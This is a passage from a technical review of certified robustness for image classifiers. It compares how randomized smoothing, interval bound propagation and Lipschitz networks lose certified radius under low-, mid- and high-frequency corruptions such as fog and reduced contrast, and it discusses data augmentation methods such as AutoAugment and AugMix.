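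In the 2021 version of their study, Sun and colleagues called the gap between guarantees under high- and low-frequency corruptions an open problem and asked for a better theoretical explanation. The argument that noise has equal power at all frequencies, while image power falls as frequency rises, predicts the direction of the gap but not its size for a given network.

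## Certified radii under low-, mid- and high-frequency corruptions

In their 2022 study, Sun and colleagues measured the gap between coarse and fine corruptions by certifying classifiers on all fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, at five levels of severity. (CIFAR-100 has the same small format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.)

Training and certification both used smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.5 on ImageNet. For every corruption and severity, Sun and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR images or 350 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. With 15 corruptions at five severities, one CIFAR classifier needed 37,500 certificates, or 3.75 billion runs of the base network. They left out the usual layer that normalises pixel values before the network, which they found shortens the radii on corrupted images. A network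 with that layer might therefore have lost more certified radius under corruption than theirs did.

### Losses in each frequency group

The table gives the average certified radius (ACR) over the five corruptions in each group and all five severities, with the change from clean images in brackets. The group means for SmoothAdv and MACER are averages of Sun and colleagues' results for individual corruptions.

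| Dataset and training | Clean | High-frequency | Mid-frequency | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation | 0.461 | 0.435 (−6%) | 0.353 (−23%) | 0.301 (−35%) |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.479 (−8%) | 0.427 (−18%) | 0.325 (−37%) |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.539 | 0.501 (−7%) | 0.436 (−19%) | 0.344 (−36%) |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian augmentation | 0.238 | 0.208 (−13%) | 0.167 (−30%) | 0.131 (−45%) |
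| ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation | 0.600 | 0.385 (−36%) | 0.228 (−62%) | 0.155 (−74%) |

(Sun and colleagues give 0.182 for the mid-frequency group on CIFAR-100. Their results for the five corruptions average 0.167, which also fits their overall mean.)

SmoothAdv and MACER give larger certified radii than Gaussian augmentation on clean images, but low-frequency corruptions reduce the radii of all three methods by about the same proportion. SmoothAdv's lead over Gaussian augmentation falls from 0.058 on clean images to about 0.025 on low-frequency corruptions. Better certified training therefore increases the radii under fog and frost without closing the gap between low- and high-frequency corruptions.

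These figures are averages over mild and severe corruptions. At the highest severity, the ACR on the low-frequency group was up to 54 per cent below its clean value.

The ACR fell more on ImageNet than on CIFAR in every group. Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, the ACR fell by 57 per cent on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues report a drop of about 30 per cent on CIFAR, which fits CIFAR-100, but the drop in their CIFAR-10 results for Gaussian augmentation is 21 per cent. The ImageNet experiment used smoothing noise twice as strong, larger images, a different network and a separate set of corrupted images, so the larger drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

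### Fog and contrast dominate the low-frequency group

The results for individual corruptions follow a less regular pattern than the group means. The table lists them for Gaussian augmentation, in descending order of ACR on CIFAR-10.

| Corruption | Group | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Gaussian noise | High | 0.448 | 0.342 |
| Shot noise | High | 0.448 | 0.324 |
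| JPEG compression | High | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| Brightness | Low | 0.439 | 0.419 |
| Impulse noise | High | 0.421 | 0.310 |
| Pixelation | High | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Snow | Low | 0.394 | 0.148 |
| Defocus blur | Mid | 0.380 | 0.174 |
| Zoom blur | Mid | 0.357 | 0.201 |
| Frost | Low | 0.347 | 0.170 |
| Frosted-glass blur | Mid | 0.346 | 0.227 |
| Elastic distortion | Mid | 0.342 | 0.325 |
| Motion blur | Mid | 0.338 | 0.212 |
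| Fog | Low | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Contrast | Low | 0.137 | 0.027 |

On CIFAR-10, low-frequency corruptions lower the ACR more than mid-frequency ones only because of fog and reduced contrast. Fog lowers it by 59 per cent and reduced contrast by 70 per cent, while brightness lowers it by 5 per cent. Fog and contrast together account for three quarters of the low-frequency group's loss. The other three low-frequency corruptions average 0.393, which is better than the mid-frequency group's 0.353. For SmoothAdv and MACER, the same three average within 0.02 of the mid-frequency group.

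On ImageNet, fog and contrast leave almost no guarantee, but they account for only about half of the low-frequency group's loss because snow and frost also reduce the ACR by more than 70 per cent. The other three low-frequency corruptions have an average ACR of 0.246, slightly above that of the mid-frequency group.

On ImageNet, the high-frequency average understates the damage from pixel noise because JPEG compression and pixelation raise it. All three kinds of noise leave a lower average certified radius (ACR) than brightness does. When Sun and colleagues added consistency regularization to training, the ACR rose from 0.385 to 0.581 on the high-frequency group but stayed at 0.013 on fog.

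### Shorter radii and wrong labels

In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) later tested seven training methods on CIFAR-10-C with σ = 0.25, using 100 images for each corruption and severity. They report accuracy as well as the ACR, so their results can show whether fog shortens the radii or makes the predicted labels wrong.

One of the seven methods was their own, CAT-RS, which estimates how reliably the network labels noisy copies of each training image. If the network labels all the copies correctly, CAT-RS also trains on the most damaging noise it can find nearby. If not, it trains on the easier copies and leaves out some of the hardest.

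For all seven methods, the average certified radius (ACR) fell least on high-frequency corruptions and most on low-frequency ones. Compared with clean images, it fell by 4 to 18 per cent on high-frequency corruptions, 12 to 27 per cent on mid-frequency ones and 30 to 39 per cent on low-frequency ones. CAT-RS had the highest ACR on clean images, 0.562, and the smallest percentage drop on low-frequency corruptions, but its ACR still fell to 0.293 on fog and 0.228 on contrast.

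Dividing the ACR by the accuracy gives the mean radius of the correctly labelled images. For Gaussian augmentation, Jeong and colleagues' results work out as follows, with abstentions counted as errors:

| Severity | Fog: accuracy | Fog: mean radius if correct | Contrast: accuracy | Contrast: mean radius if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77% | 0.55 | 77% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.53 | 66% | 0.50 |
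| 2 | 65% | 0.39 | 49% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.31 | 39% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.25 | 18% | 0.26 |

Between the first and second levels of fog, accuracy falls by only 3 points but the mean radius falls by more than a quarter. At higher levels, most of the further loss comes from misclassification. Across all severities, fog reduces accuracy and the mean radius by about the same proportion, while contrast reduces accuracy proportionally more. The table probably understates how much the radii shrink, because the images still classified correctly under severe fog are likely to be those that had large radii without it.

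The certified radius can shrink even when a large majority of the votes still favours the same label. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.53 requires about 98 per cent of the votes and a radius of 0.39 about 94 per cent. Sun, Mao and colleagues criticise the ACR for this sensitivity to small changes in an already large majority. A classifier can therefore lose much of its guarantee in light fog while still labelling most of the pictures correctly. This does not hold at the highest severity, where accuracy on reduced contrast was 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

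With 100 images, an accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small differences between neighbouring levels could be chance. The clean row also uses a larger set of test images. The fall in accuracy from one end of the table to the other is far too large for chance or the difference in test sets to explain.

Jeong and colleagues also ran their classifiers on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with fifteen types of corruption. Fog gave the lowest ACR for every training method, between 0.09 and 0.12. Brightness was no longer harmless and reduced accuracy to 69 per cent for SmoothAdv and 65 per cent for CAT-RS. *CTBENCH* (2024), which tested networks with deterministic certificates, also found that brightness was the MNIST-C corruption against which certified training did not help. This supports the earlier suggestion that networks tolerate changes in brightness if their training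 images already vary in brightness, as photographs do. But MNIST digits are always light strokes on a black background.

### Reduced contrast as stronger noise

Classifying contrast as a low-frequency corruption is questionable. Reducing contrast multiplies every frequency component of the image except the mean by the same factor c, so the change relative to the original image is equally large at every nonzero frequency. A contrast change is therefore neither high- nor low-frequency by the relative measure that classes white noise as high-frequency.

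There is also a possible explanation for the damage that doesn't involve spectral bias. It is an inference from how smoothing works, and Sun and colleagues did not test it. Write m for the picture's mean brightness. A picture with reduced contrast is m + c(x − m), and smoothing adds noise ε with standard deviation σ. The base classifier therefore receives

m + c(x − m) + ε = m + c(x − m + ε/c).

The expression in brackets is the full-contrast image with noise of standard deviation σ/c. Multiplying it by c and adding m does not change how much information it contains. Halving the contrast at σ = 0.25 therefore hides as much of the image as doubling the noise to 0.5 would.

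The radius also shrinks because a perturbation of norm 0.1 on a half-contrast picture has the same effect as one of norm 0.2 on the original. For a two-class linear classifier whose boundary passes through the uniform grey picture m, halving the contrast halves the picture's distance to the boundary, whichever frequencies the classifier relies on.

Putting the two effects together, suppose a classifier handles reduced contrast as well as another classifier, trained with noise σ/c, handles ordinary pictures. Its ACR should then be

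ACR(contrast c, noise σ) = c × ACR(full contrast, noise σ/c).

We can check this against Jeong and colleagues' results, which also include clean ACRs at larger noise levels. For Gaussian augmentation, the clean ACR is 0.424 at σ = 0.25 and 0.525 at σ = 0.5. Halving the contrast should therefore leave an ACR of 0.5 × 0.525, or about 0.26. The public CIFAR-10-C code halves the contrast (c = 0.5) at severity level 2, where the measured ACR was 0.166.

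Stronger effective noise would thus account for about 60 per cent of the drop from 0.424 to 0.166. Across the seven training methods, the share ranges from 54 to 73 per cent. This is a rough estimate, since it uses one severity level and 100 corrupted images. The rest could occur because the network relies too heavily on coarse features or because it never saw such dull pictures in training.

The same reasoning fits much of the ranking in the table of corruptions:

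- Brightness adds a constant, apart from some clipping of the brightest pixels, so it leaves the picture's detail as strong as before.
- The benchmark's fog adds a haze and then scales the result back into the permitted range, so the scene underneath loses contrast.
- Blur weakens fine and intermediate detail, some of which would otherwise have been visible through the smoothing noise.
- JPEG compression and pixelation mostly remove detail that the smoothing noise had already hidden.

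It may also explain why contrast is so much more damaging on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C code reduces contrast to between 40 and 5 per cent of the original. With σ = 0.5, this is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of between 1.25 and 10 to a full-contrast image whose pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Hardly any classifier could recover the object at the upper end of that noise range.

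### Coarse noise without a loss of contrast

Stronger effective noise can't be the whole explanation, because certified classifiers are also weak against low-frequency perturbations that don't change the image's contrast, such as the waves in the certified heat map.

A second set of corruptions gives similar evidence. Sun and colleagues also certified their classifiers on CIFAR-10-C̄, CIFAR-100-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄, which contain ten new corruptions each. Two of these are brown noise, whose power falls with frequency, and blue noise, whose power rises with it. For Gaussian augmentation, the ACRs were:

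| Dataset | Blue noise (fine) | Brown noise (coarse) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.351 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.151 | 0.070 |
| ImageNet | 0.394 | 0.284 |

The coarse noise did more damage on all three datasets. The two kinds of noise may differ in overall strength, so the size of the gap is less informative than its direction. The heat map avoids this problem by giving every wave the same norm.

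Networks without smoothing show the same weakness. Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise and tested it without added noise, and it did worse on fog and contrast than an ordinary network. Sun and colleagues also found the weakness in classifiers with a deterministic certificate, which a later section covers.

Spectral bias and stronger effective noise therefore probably both contribute to the results for fog, but how much each contributes is unknown. An experiment could separate them by applying the two steps of the fog corruption to different sets of images. One set would receive the haze but keep its contrast, with pixel values allowed to exceed the normal range. The other would receive no haze but lose as much contrast as it would under fog. If the haze alone caused most of the drop in ACR, the drop would be due mainly to the classifier's sensitivity to coarse perturbations.

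The images without haze would need a further comparison, because a network may also do badly on low-contrast images if it was trained on too few of them. Retraining the base classifier on images of varied contrast would remove that disadvantage. If its ACR then rose to about the level the formula predicts, the remaining loss would be due to the smoothing noise. None of the studies discussed here ran either experiment.

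### Comparison with empirically robust classifiers

Sun and colleagues conclude that the certified classifiers' drop under low-frequency corruptions reflects a shortcoming of the method, rather than corruptions too severe for any classifier. They point to three networks that have no certificate but were among the most accurate on CIFAR-10-C. All three stayed accurate on every group of corruptions and at every severity. One used AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly distorted copies of each picture. The other two came from Kireev and colleagues' work on adversarial training against common corruptions and from Rebuffi and colleagues' work on data augmentation for adversarial training.

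The comparison shows that the corrupted images still contain enough information to identify the object. It is weaker evidence about certified classifiers, because it compares one group's accuracy with the other's certified radii. Jeong and colleagues' results for light fog show that radii can shrink considerably while accuracy hardly changes. Comparing the accuracy of both groups would have been fairer, but Sun and colleagues chose not to use accuracy as a measure in their main experiment.

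The training also differed, since AugMix exposes a network to many kinds of distortion, while the certified networks saw only Gaussian noise and, for SmoothAdv, adversarial perturbations. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from the variety of the training images rather than from certification. Sun and colleagues also picked the three comparison networks for their good results on CIFAR-10-C, so those networks were bound to do well on it.

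A smoothed classifier also has to recognise each image through added noise, while the comparison networks do not. A lorry in fog may be easy to recognise in the original image but impossible once noise with σ = 0.25 covers its faint outline. A better control would be the same classifier without smoothing.

### Diffusion-denoised classifiers

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, come close to such a control. They fine-tuned a CLIP network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, both by itself and inside a smoothed classifier with a diffusion denoiser. They also tested a multi-scale version that smooths first with σ = 0.5, then with σ = 0.25 if the vote is indecisive. They tuned this version's denoiser to be less confident when it is wrong.

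| Images | CLIP alone | Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | Multi-scale smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 83.7% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| JPEG compression | 88.5% | 85.8% | 89.3% |
| Brightness | 97.8% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Frost | 96.0% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Fog | 97.0% | 78.9% | 86.0% |
| Contrast | 97.5% | 75.7% | 81.2% |

Without smoothing, CLIP lost little accuracy on fog or reduced contrast and was least accurate on Gaussian noise. Smoothing reversed this pattern, raising accuracy slightly on Gaussian noise but lowering it by 18 points on fog and 22 on contrast, compared with 9 on clean images. The smoothed classifier averaged 87 per cent accuracy on high-frequency corruptions, 86 on mid-frequency ones and 82 on low-frequency ones.

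The true loss is larger than these numbers because, when a smoothed classifier abstained, Jeong and Shin scored the label CLIP gave by itself, which is nearly always right on fog and contrast.

This CLIP network was not trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images, so noise training can't have made it depend on coarse features. Its failure on low-contrast images must come from the smoothing noise or the denoiser. The smoothing noise would fit the σ/c account, because noise with σ = 0.5 hides more of a low-contrast image than of a high-contrast one. But the denoiser may also have learned what ordinary photographs look like and reconstruct low-contrast images incorrectly. Multi-scale smoothing gained 7 points on fog and under 4 on clean images, perhaps because its weaker noise leaves more of the faint scene visible. It also used a different denoiser, so the gain doesn't show whether the noise or the denoiser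 caused the failure.

Jeong and Shin report only accuracy for low-, mid- and high-frequency corruptions. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the certified radii of diffusion-denoised classifiers under these corruptions. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), which introduced smoothing with off-the-shelf diffusion models, certified only the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images.

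In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use "covariate shift" to mean the difference between a clean image and the denoiser's imperfect reconstruction of it. They train the base classifier to cope with this shift by searching for the noise that makes the reconstruction most misleading. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 74 per cent at a radius of 0.5, compared with 68 per cent for fine-tuning on randomly chosen noise. They measured this on uncorrupted images, so it is unknown whether the improvement would hold under fog.

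## Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks

A smoothed classifier uses random noise both in training and when classifying images, so its results can't show whether the weakness to coarse corruptions comes from the noise or from certification itself. Deterministic certificates can help separate the two because they are computed from the network's weights without adding noise. The two main kinds are interval bounds, which usually assume a limit on the change to each pixel, and Lipschitz networks, which usually assume a limit on the l2 norm of the whole change.

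### Passing a box through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from a box containing every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's. It then computes, layer by layer, an interval guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. *CTBENCH* illustrates this with a tiny network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does the final output, which means it can't be negative anywhere in the box.

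A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns a box with centre c and half-widths r into one with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At the last layer, the label is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The training loss uses these worst-case scores, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

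The intervals are often wider than necessary because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. For example, when x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ and another that computes x₁ − x₂ both have the interval −2 to 2. Adding these intervals gives −4 to 4, but the neurons' sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. These errors grow exponentially with depth. CROWN-IBP, a refinement of IBP, bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines and uses those lines to bound the final scores, which preserves some of the dependence.

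Keeping the intervals narrow lowers accuracy considerably. The seven-layer network in *CTBENCH* labels 91 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training. After IBP training at ε = 8/255, it labels 49 per cent correctly and certifies 35 per cent. An adversarially trained version labels 79 per cent correctly, but the verification program could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

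The box itself does not favour coarse or fine content. Moving within it changes a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the score's absolute weights. If the weights form a single wave of norm 1 in a 32-by-32 greyscale picture, that sum is between about 23 and 32, whatever the wave's spatial frequency. At ε = 8/255, the wave is useful for certification only if a picture lies at least 0.7 to 1.0 from the decision boundary along it. Coarse waves are more likely to meet this requirement because they are stronger in photographs.

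### Corrupted images without smoothing noise

Sun and colleagues tested CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10-C to check their results for smoothing. They used an 18-layer network because CROWN-IBP's bounds were so loose on the 110-layer network in their main experiments that they certified almost nothing. The table shows the share of images that each method labelled correctly and certified at radius 0.25 on the 18-layer network, with the change from clean images in brackets.

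| Method | Clean | High-frequency | Mid-frequency | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 39.1% | 37.0% (−5%) | 34.2% (−13%) | 24.9% (−36%) |
| Smoothing, Gaussian augmentation | 65.0% | 61.6% (−5%) | 52.9% (−19%) | 42.8% (−34%) |

CROWN-IBP certifies far fewer images than smoothing, but high- and low-frequency corruptions reduce both totals by almost the same proportion. The proportions differ more for mid-frequency corruptions, although this could be chance. If CROWN-IBP had lost 19 per cent, as smoothing did, it would have certified 31.8 per cent of the images. That is 2.4 points below the actual result, and the standard error for 500 images is about 2 points.

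The radius of 0.25 must be measured in the l2 norm, which Sun and colleagues use to define certified radii. An l-infinity radius of that size would allow every pixel to change by 0.25, about eight times the 8/255 at which IBP certifies only 35 per cent of images in *CTBENCH*.

Certified classifiers can therefore be weak under low-frequency corruptions even without smoothing noise. The noise could still cause much of the weakness in smoothed classifiers, because two methods can lose the same proportion of their accuracy for different reasons.

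The test also can't show that the CROWN-IBP network relies on coarse features because, as with smoothing, reduced contrast can shrink certified radii whichever frequencies a network uses. Sun and colleagues did not publish CROWN-IBP's results for individual corruptions, so it is unknown how much of the low-frequency loss came from contrast.

### Relative accuracy in CTBENCH

*CTBENCH* compares six certified training methods with standard and adversarial training on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C. It divides each network's standard accuracy on corrupted images, not its certified accuracy, by its accuracy on clean images. Because this ratio measures how much of its own accuracy a network keeps, a less accurate network can score higher. In Yin and colleagues' results on reduced contrast, for example, the adversarially trained network has a ratio of 0.89 (77/87) and the standard network 0.85 (82/96),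 although the standard network is 5 points more accurate on the reduced-contrast images.

On MNIST-C, certified training improved the ratio for most corruptions. Certified and adversarial training both failed on brightness. Certified training helped more than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, but less on images with an added stripe. The methods that certified the most clean images were not consistently the best on corrupted ones.

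On CIFAR-10-C, both kinds of training helped with noise, blur and pixelation but made networks less resilient than ordinary ones to changes in brightness and contrast. This broadly agrees with Sun and colleagues' results, since noise and pixelation are high-frequency corruptions and contrast was the most damaging low-frequency one. The brightness result may still be consistent with the small loss that Sun and colleagues found for smoothing, because a network can lose little accuracy and still be less resilient than an ordinary one. In Yin and colleagues' results, for example, the noise-trained network kept 98 per cent of its clean accuracy under brightening, while the ordinary one kept 99 per cent.

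Networks given certified or adversarial training cope better with pixel noise than with brightening. *CTBENCH* suggests that such training protects only the immediate neighbourhood of each picture, and that global changes such as brightening fall outside it. But distance alone can't explain the difference, because the noise is further away by the measure used in training, the largest change to any value. Pixel noise with standard deviation 0.04 has about the same l2 norm as brightening every value by 0.04, but its largest change is typically about 0.15, nearly five times the 8/255 used in training. The brightening never changes a value by more than 0.04. The direction of a change must therefore matter as well as its size.

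### Certificates from a limit on slope

*CTBENCH* covers only limits on the change to each pixel, because intervals describe an l2 ball poorly. Lipschitz networks avoid this problem. In a 1-Lipschitz network, moving the picture by an l2 distance t moves the list of class scores by a distance of at most t. The gap between two scores closes fastest if one falls by t/√2 and the other rises by t/√2, so it shrinks by at most √2 t. If the leading score exceeds the runner-up by a margin M, the certified radius is

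R = M/√2.

Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 image to show why the limit matters. An ordinary network gave the correct class a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

To build such a network, designers make every layer 1-Lipschitz, since a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix never lengthens a vector. A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges turns each wave into a wave of the same spatial frequency and mixes the channels by a matrix specific to that frequency. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when none of these matrices lengthens a vector.

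An ordinary network can amplify faint detail without limit, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot amplify any frequency. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour removes uniform brightness and doubles the strength of the finest stripes, so a 1-Lipschitz layer can use it only at half strength. The limit on amplification is the same for coarse and fine waves, so any preference for coarse content must come from the images.

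### Why large margins favour coarse features

If a classifier correctly labels two pictures of different classes a distance d apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than d, because otherwise some picture between them would need both labels. This holds for every kind of certificate, including smoothing. If the two pictures differ only in a fine texture of norm 0.1, their radii average at most 0.05. To certify both at 0.25, a classifier needs features that separate them by at least 0.5.

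This limit applies to all the fine detail combined, because many weak differences can add up. If the difference between two pictures follows Mao and Li's power law, the 48 coarsest waves hold nearly four fifths of its squared norm and the other 975 hold the rest. For a classifier that used only those 975 waves, the pictures would be a little under half as far apart. Requiring a large radius therefore favours coarse features without ruling out fine ones.

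The linear example from the discussion of noise training shows how strong the effect can be. A coarse feature had class means at ±1 and variance 1, and a fine one had means at ±0.1 and variance 0.005. If we choose the weights w to maximise the average margin of a 1-Lipschitz linear classifier, we maximise Σ w_i m_i while keeping Σ w_i² at 1 or less. The solution is

w_i ∝ m_i.

These weights don't depend on the variances, so the fine feature loses the advantage of varying little within each class. Noise training approaches the same weights as σ grows without limit. The coarse feature now supplies 99 per cent of the average picture's score, compared with 33 per cent for the most accurate classifier. A coarse shift of 1.01 is enough to change that picture's label, compared with 3 for the most accurate classifier. Accuracy falls from 96 to 84 per cent. In this model, maximising the margin alone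 creates the same weakness to coarse shifts as training with strong noise.

The limit on slope has this effect only if training also rewards large margins. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two settings of one loss function. The first setting rescaled the scores so that margin size did not matter, and the network reached 93.2 per cent accuracy but certified no images at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The second rewarded larger margins and gave 76.8 per cent accuracy and 61.7 per cent certified accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore use faint features to classify images, but those features can't provide useful certificates.

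In practice, training rarely maximises the average margin. One common loss, which Brau and colleagues describe, stops decreasing once an image's margin reaches √2 times a target radius. A smaller target should let the network use more fine features, so reliance on coarse content should increase with the target radius. None of the studies discussed here tested this.

### Directions with little variation

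Prach and Lampert also tested directly whether CIFAR-10 contains faint features that help ordinary networks but not certified ones. They computed the principal components of the training images, which are 3,072 perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the components, converted the result back into images, and trained an ordinary and a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network on these images. The table shows performance on test images reduced in the same way, with certification at radius 0.14.

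| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Components 513 to 3072 hold 2 per cent of the variance but are enough for an ordinary network to reach 85 per cent accuracy. With these components alone, the Lipschitz network certified 9 per cent of the images, no better than guessing among ten classes, and did no better on its training images. Removing these components from the full images lowered its score by only 1 point.

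The images in this subspace are far enough apart to certify. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two typical images still differ by about 2.8 after the reduction, ten times the 0.28 needed to certify both at 0.14. But most of that distance comes from variation between individual pictures that does not indicate their class. The Lipschitz network apparently could not find differences between the classes that were both consistent and large enough. For the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02 per cent of the variance, typical images differ by only about 0.28, so distance alone makes certification nearly impossible. An ordinary network still reached 39 per cent accuracy on these components.

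The problem with the high-variance components is poor generalisation. With only the first 16, the Lipschitz network certified 64 per cent of its training images but 31 per cent of the test images. Prach and Lampert built an artificial task in which this gap is extreme. Each example has many large features, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. One tiny extra feature also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature to classify every example correctly. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, which takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. A certified classifier may therefore depend on large features even where they are hard to learn from, because it cannot use the tiny ones.

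In photographs, low variance largely corresponds to high spatial frequency, because the leading components are roughly coarse waves. But the components also separate colours, and a coarse difference in colour can vary less across the dataset than a finer pattern of light and dark. The experiment supports the margin argument, which concerns the size of features, but it measures the role of spatial frequency only indirectly. Repeating it with bands of spatial frequency instead of components would measure that role directly.

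### Lipschitz limits and function frequency

A Lipschitz limit acts directly on function frequency. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* proves that the Lipschitz constant K of a smooth function f, which is its steepest slope, satisfies

K ≤ ∫ 2π‖ζ‖ |f̂(ζ)| dζ,

where f̂(ζ) is the strength of the component of f with function frequency ζ. Rapidly oscillating components contribute more to the bound in proportion to their frequency.

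Such a limit can restrict a score that depends on the lowest spatial frequency more than one that depends on the highest, as the two artificial scores from the first section show. The score sin(200πb), where b is mean brightness, depends on the lowest. It repeats after a distance of 0.32, so its steepest slope is 2π/0.32, or about 20, and a 1-Lipschitz network could include it only at a twentieth of its strength. The checkerboard score depends on the highest, but its slope is exactly 1, so the network could include it in full.

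The thesis also bounds how much deleting a band of frequencies from a function's input can change its output. This result uses the same ζ for the image's frequencies and the function's frequencies. For CIFAR-10, the image's frequencies lie on a two-dimensional grid, while the function's lie in a 3,072-dimensional space, so the bound can't show that a Lipschitz limit suppresses fine detail.

An experiment in the thesis gives better evidence of a connection. Small convolutional networks, with no limit on their slope, were trained on versions of CIFAR-10 that kept different amounts of fine detail. Networks trained on more fine detail had steeper slopes, measured both by the largest gradient over 500 validation images and by an upper bound computed from the weights. We would expect this from the margin argument, since a network has to amplify faint features to use them. However, the experiment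 used only one architecture and one random seed.

### A missing test on Lipschitz networks

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the certified radii of Lipschitz networks separately for coarse and fine perturbations. Papers usually report accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy at a few radii. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022), for example, reports a CIFAR-10 network with 79.6 per cent accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy of 66.8 per cent at radius 36/255, 53.2 per cent at 72/255 and 38.6 per cent at 108/255.

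The amount of computation required can't explain the gap. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network, so a heat map with 514 waves and 200 images per wave would take about 103,000 runs, compared with 10 billion for smoothing. Certifying all of CIFAR-10-C would take 750,000 runs, one per image.

The published figures also give a rough prediction of how reduced contrast affects certified accuracy. If a network's margins shrink in proportion to contrast, certifying a half-contrast image at 36/255 is as hard as certifying the original at 72/255. Halving the contrast would then reduce certified accuracy from 66.8 to 53.2 per cent, a relative drop of about a fifth, and reducing contrast to a third would lower it by about two fifths. A larger loss would need another explanation, such as reliance on coarse features or a lack of low-contrast training images. Adding single waves of equal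 norm would be a cleaner test, because it leaves the image's contrast unchanged.

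## Training on images altered across the spectrum

The obvious remedy for a weakness to fog is to train on coarse noise as well as pixel noise. Yin and colleagues tried this in 2019 with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. They measured the typical strength of the fog corruption at each spatial frequency, then built random noise with the same spectrum and added it to the training images. The network trained on this "fog noise" was less accurate on real fog at every severity:

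| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves. But unlike added noise, fog also lowers the contrast of the scene behind it.

Another of their experiments suggests that robustness to one low-frequency corruption carries over poorly to another. They held out one corruption at a time and trained on the others at the same severity. When they held out fog, accuracy on it rose only from 90.0 to 90.6 per cent, even though the training corruptions included contrast and brightness. When they held out shot noise, the training corruptions included similar kinds of noise, and accuracy rose from 68 to 93 per cent.

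### Varied transformations

AutoAugment worked much better on fog. It is a mixture of image transformations, such as rotations and colour changes, that a search algorithm selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast operations because the test set includes both as corruptions. Accuracy still rose from 90 to 95 per cent on fog and from 82 to 95 per cent on contrast. Average accuracy over fifteen corruptions rose from 77 to 86 per cent, and accuracy fell only on pixelation.

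Some of the remaining operations may still have resembled the test corruptions. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) also removed the colour, sharpness and Cutout operations (Cutout blanks out part of the picture). With this reduced set, AutoAugment lowered a smaller network's average error on CIFAR-10-C only from 26.9 to 23.9 per cent. The networks differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the removed operations.

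AugMix makes three altered copies of a picture, applying one to three randomly chosen transformations to each. It averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. A consistency loss penalises the network for giving different predictions on the original and two such mixtures. On CIFAR-10-C, applying random transformations without mixing reduced the smaller network's error from 26.9 to 17.0 per cent. Adding the mixing reduced it to 13.1 per cent, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2 per cent.

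AugMix also reduced errors on ImageNet-C by 27 per cent for contrast and 11 per cent for fog. It may help more with contrast because two of its standard operations stretch a picture's range of brightness. The network was therefore trained on images with varied contrast, though not on the test set's contrast corruption.

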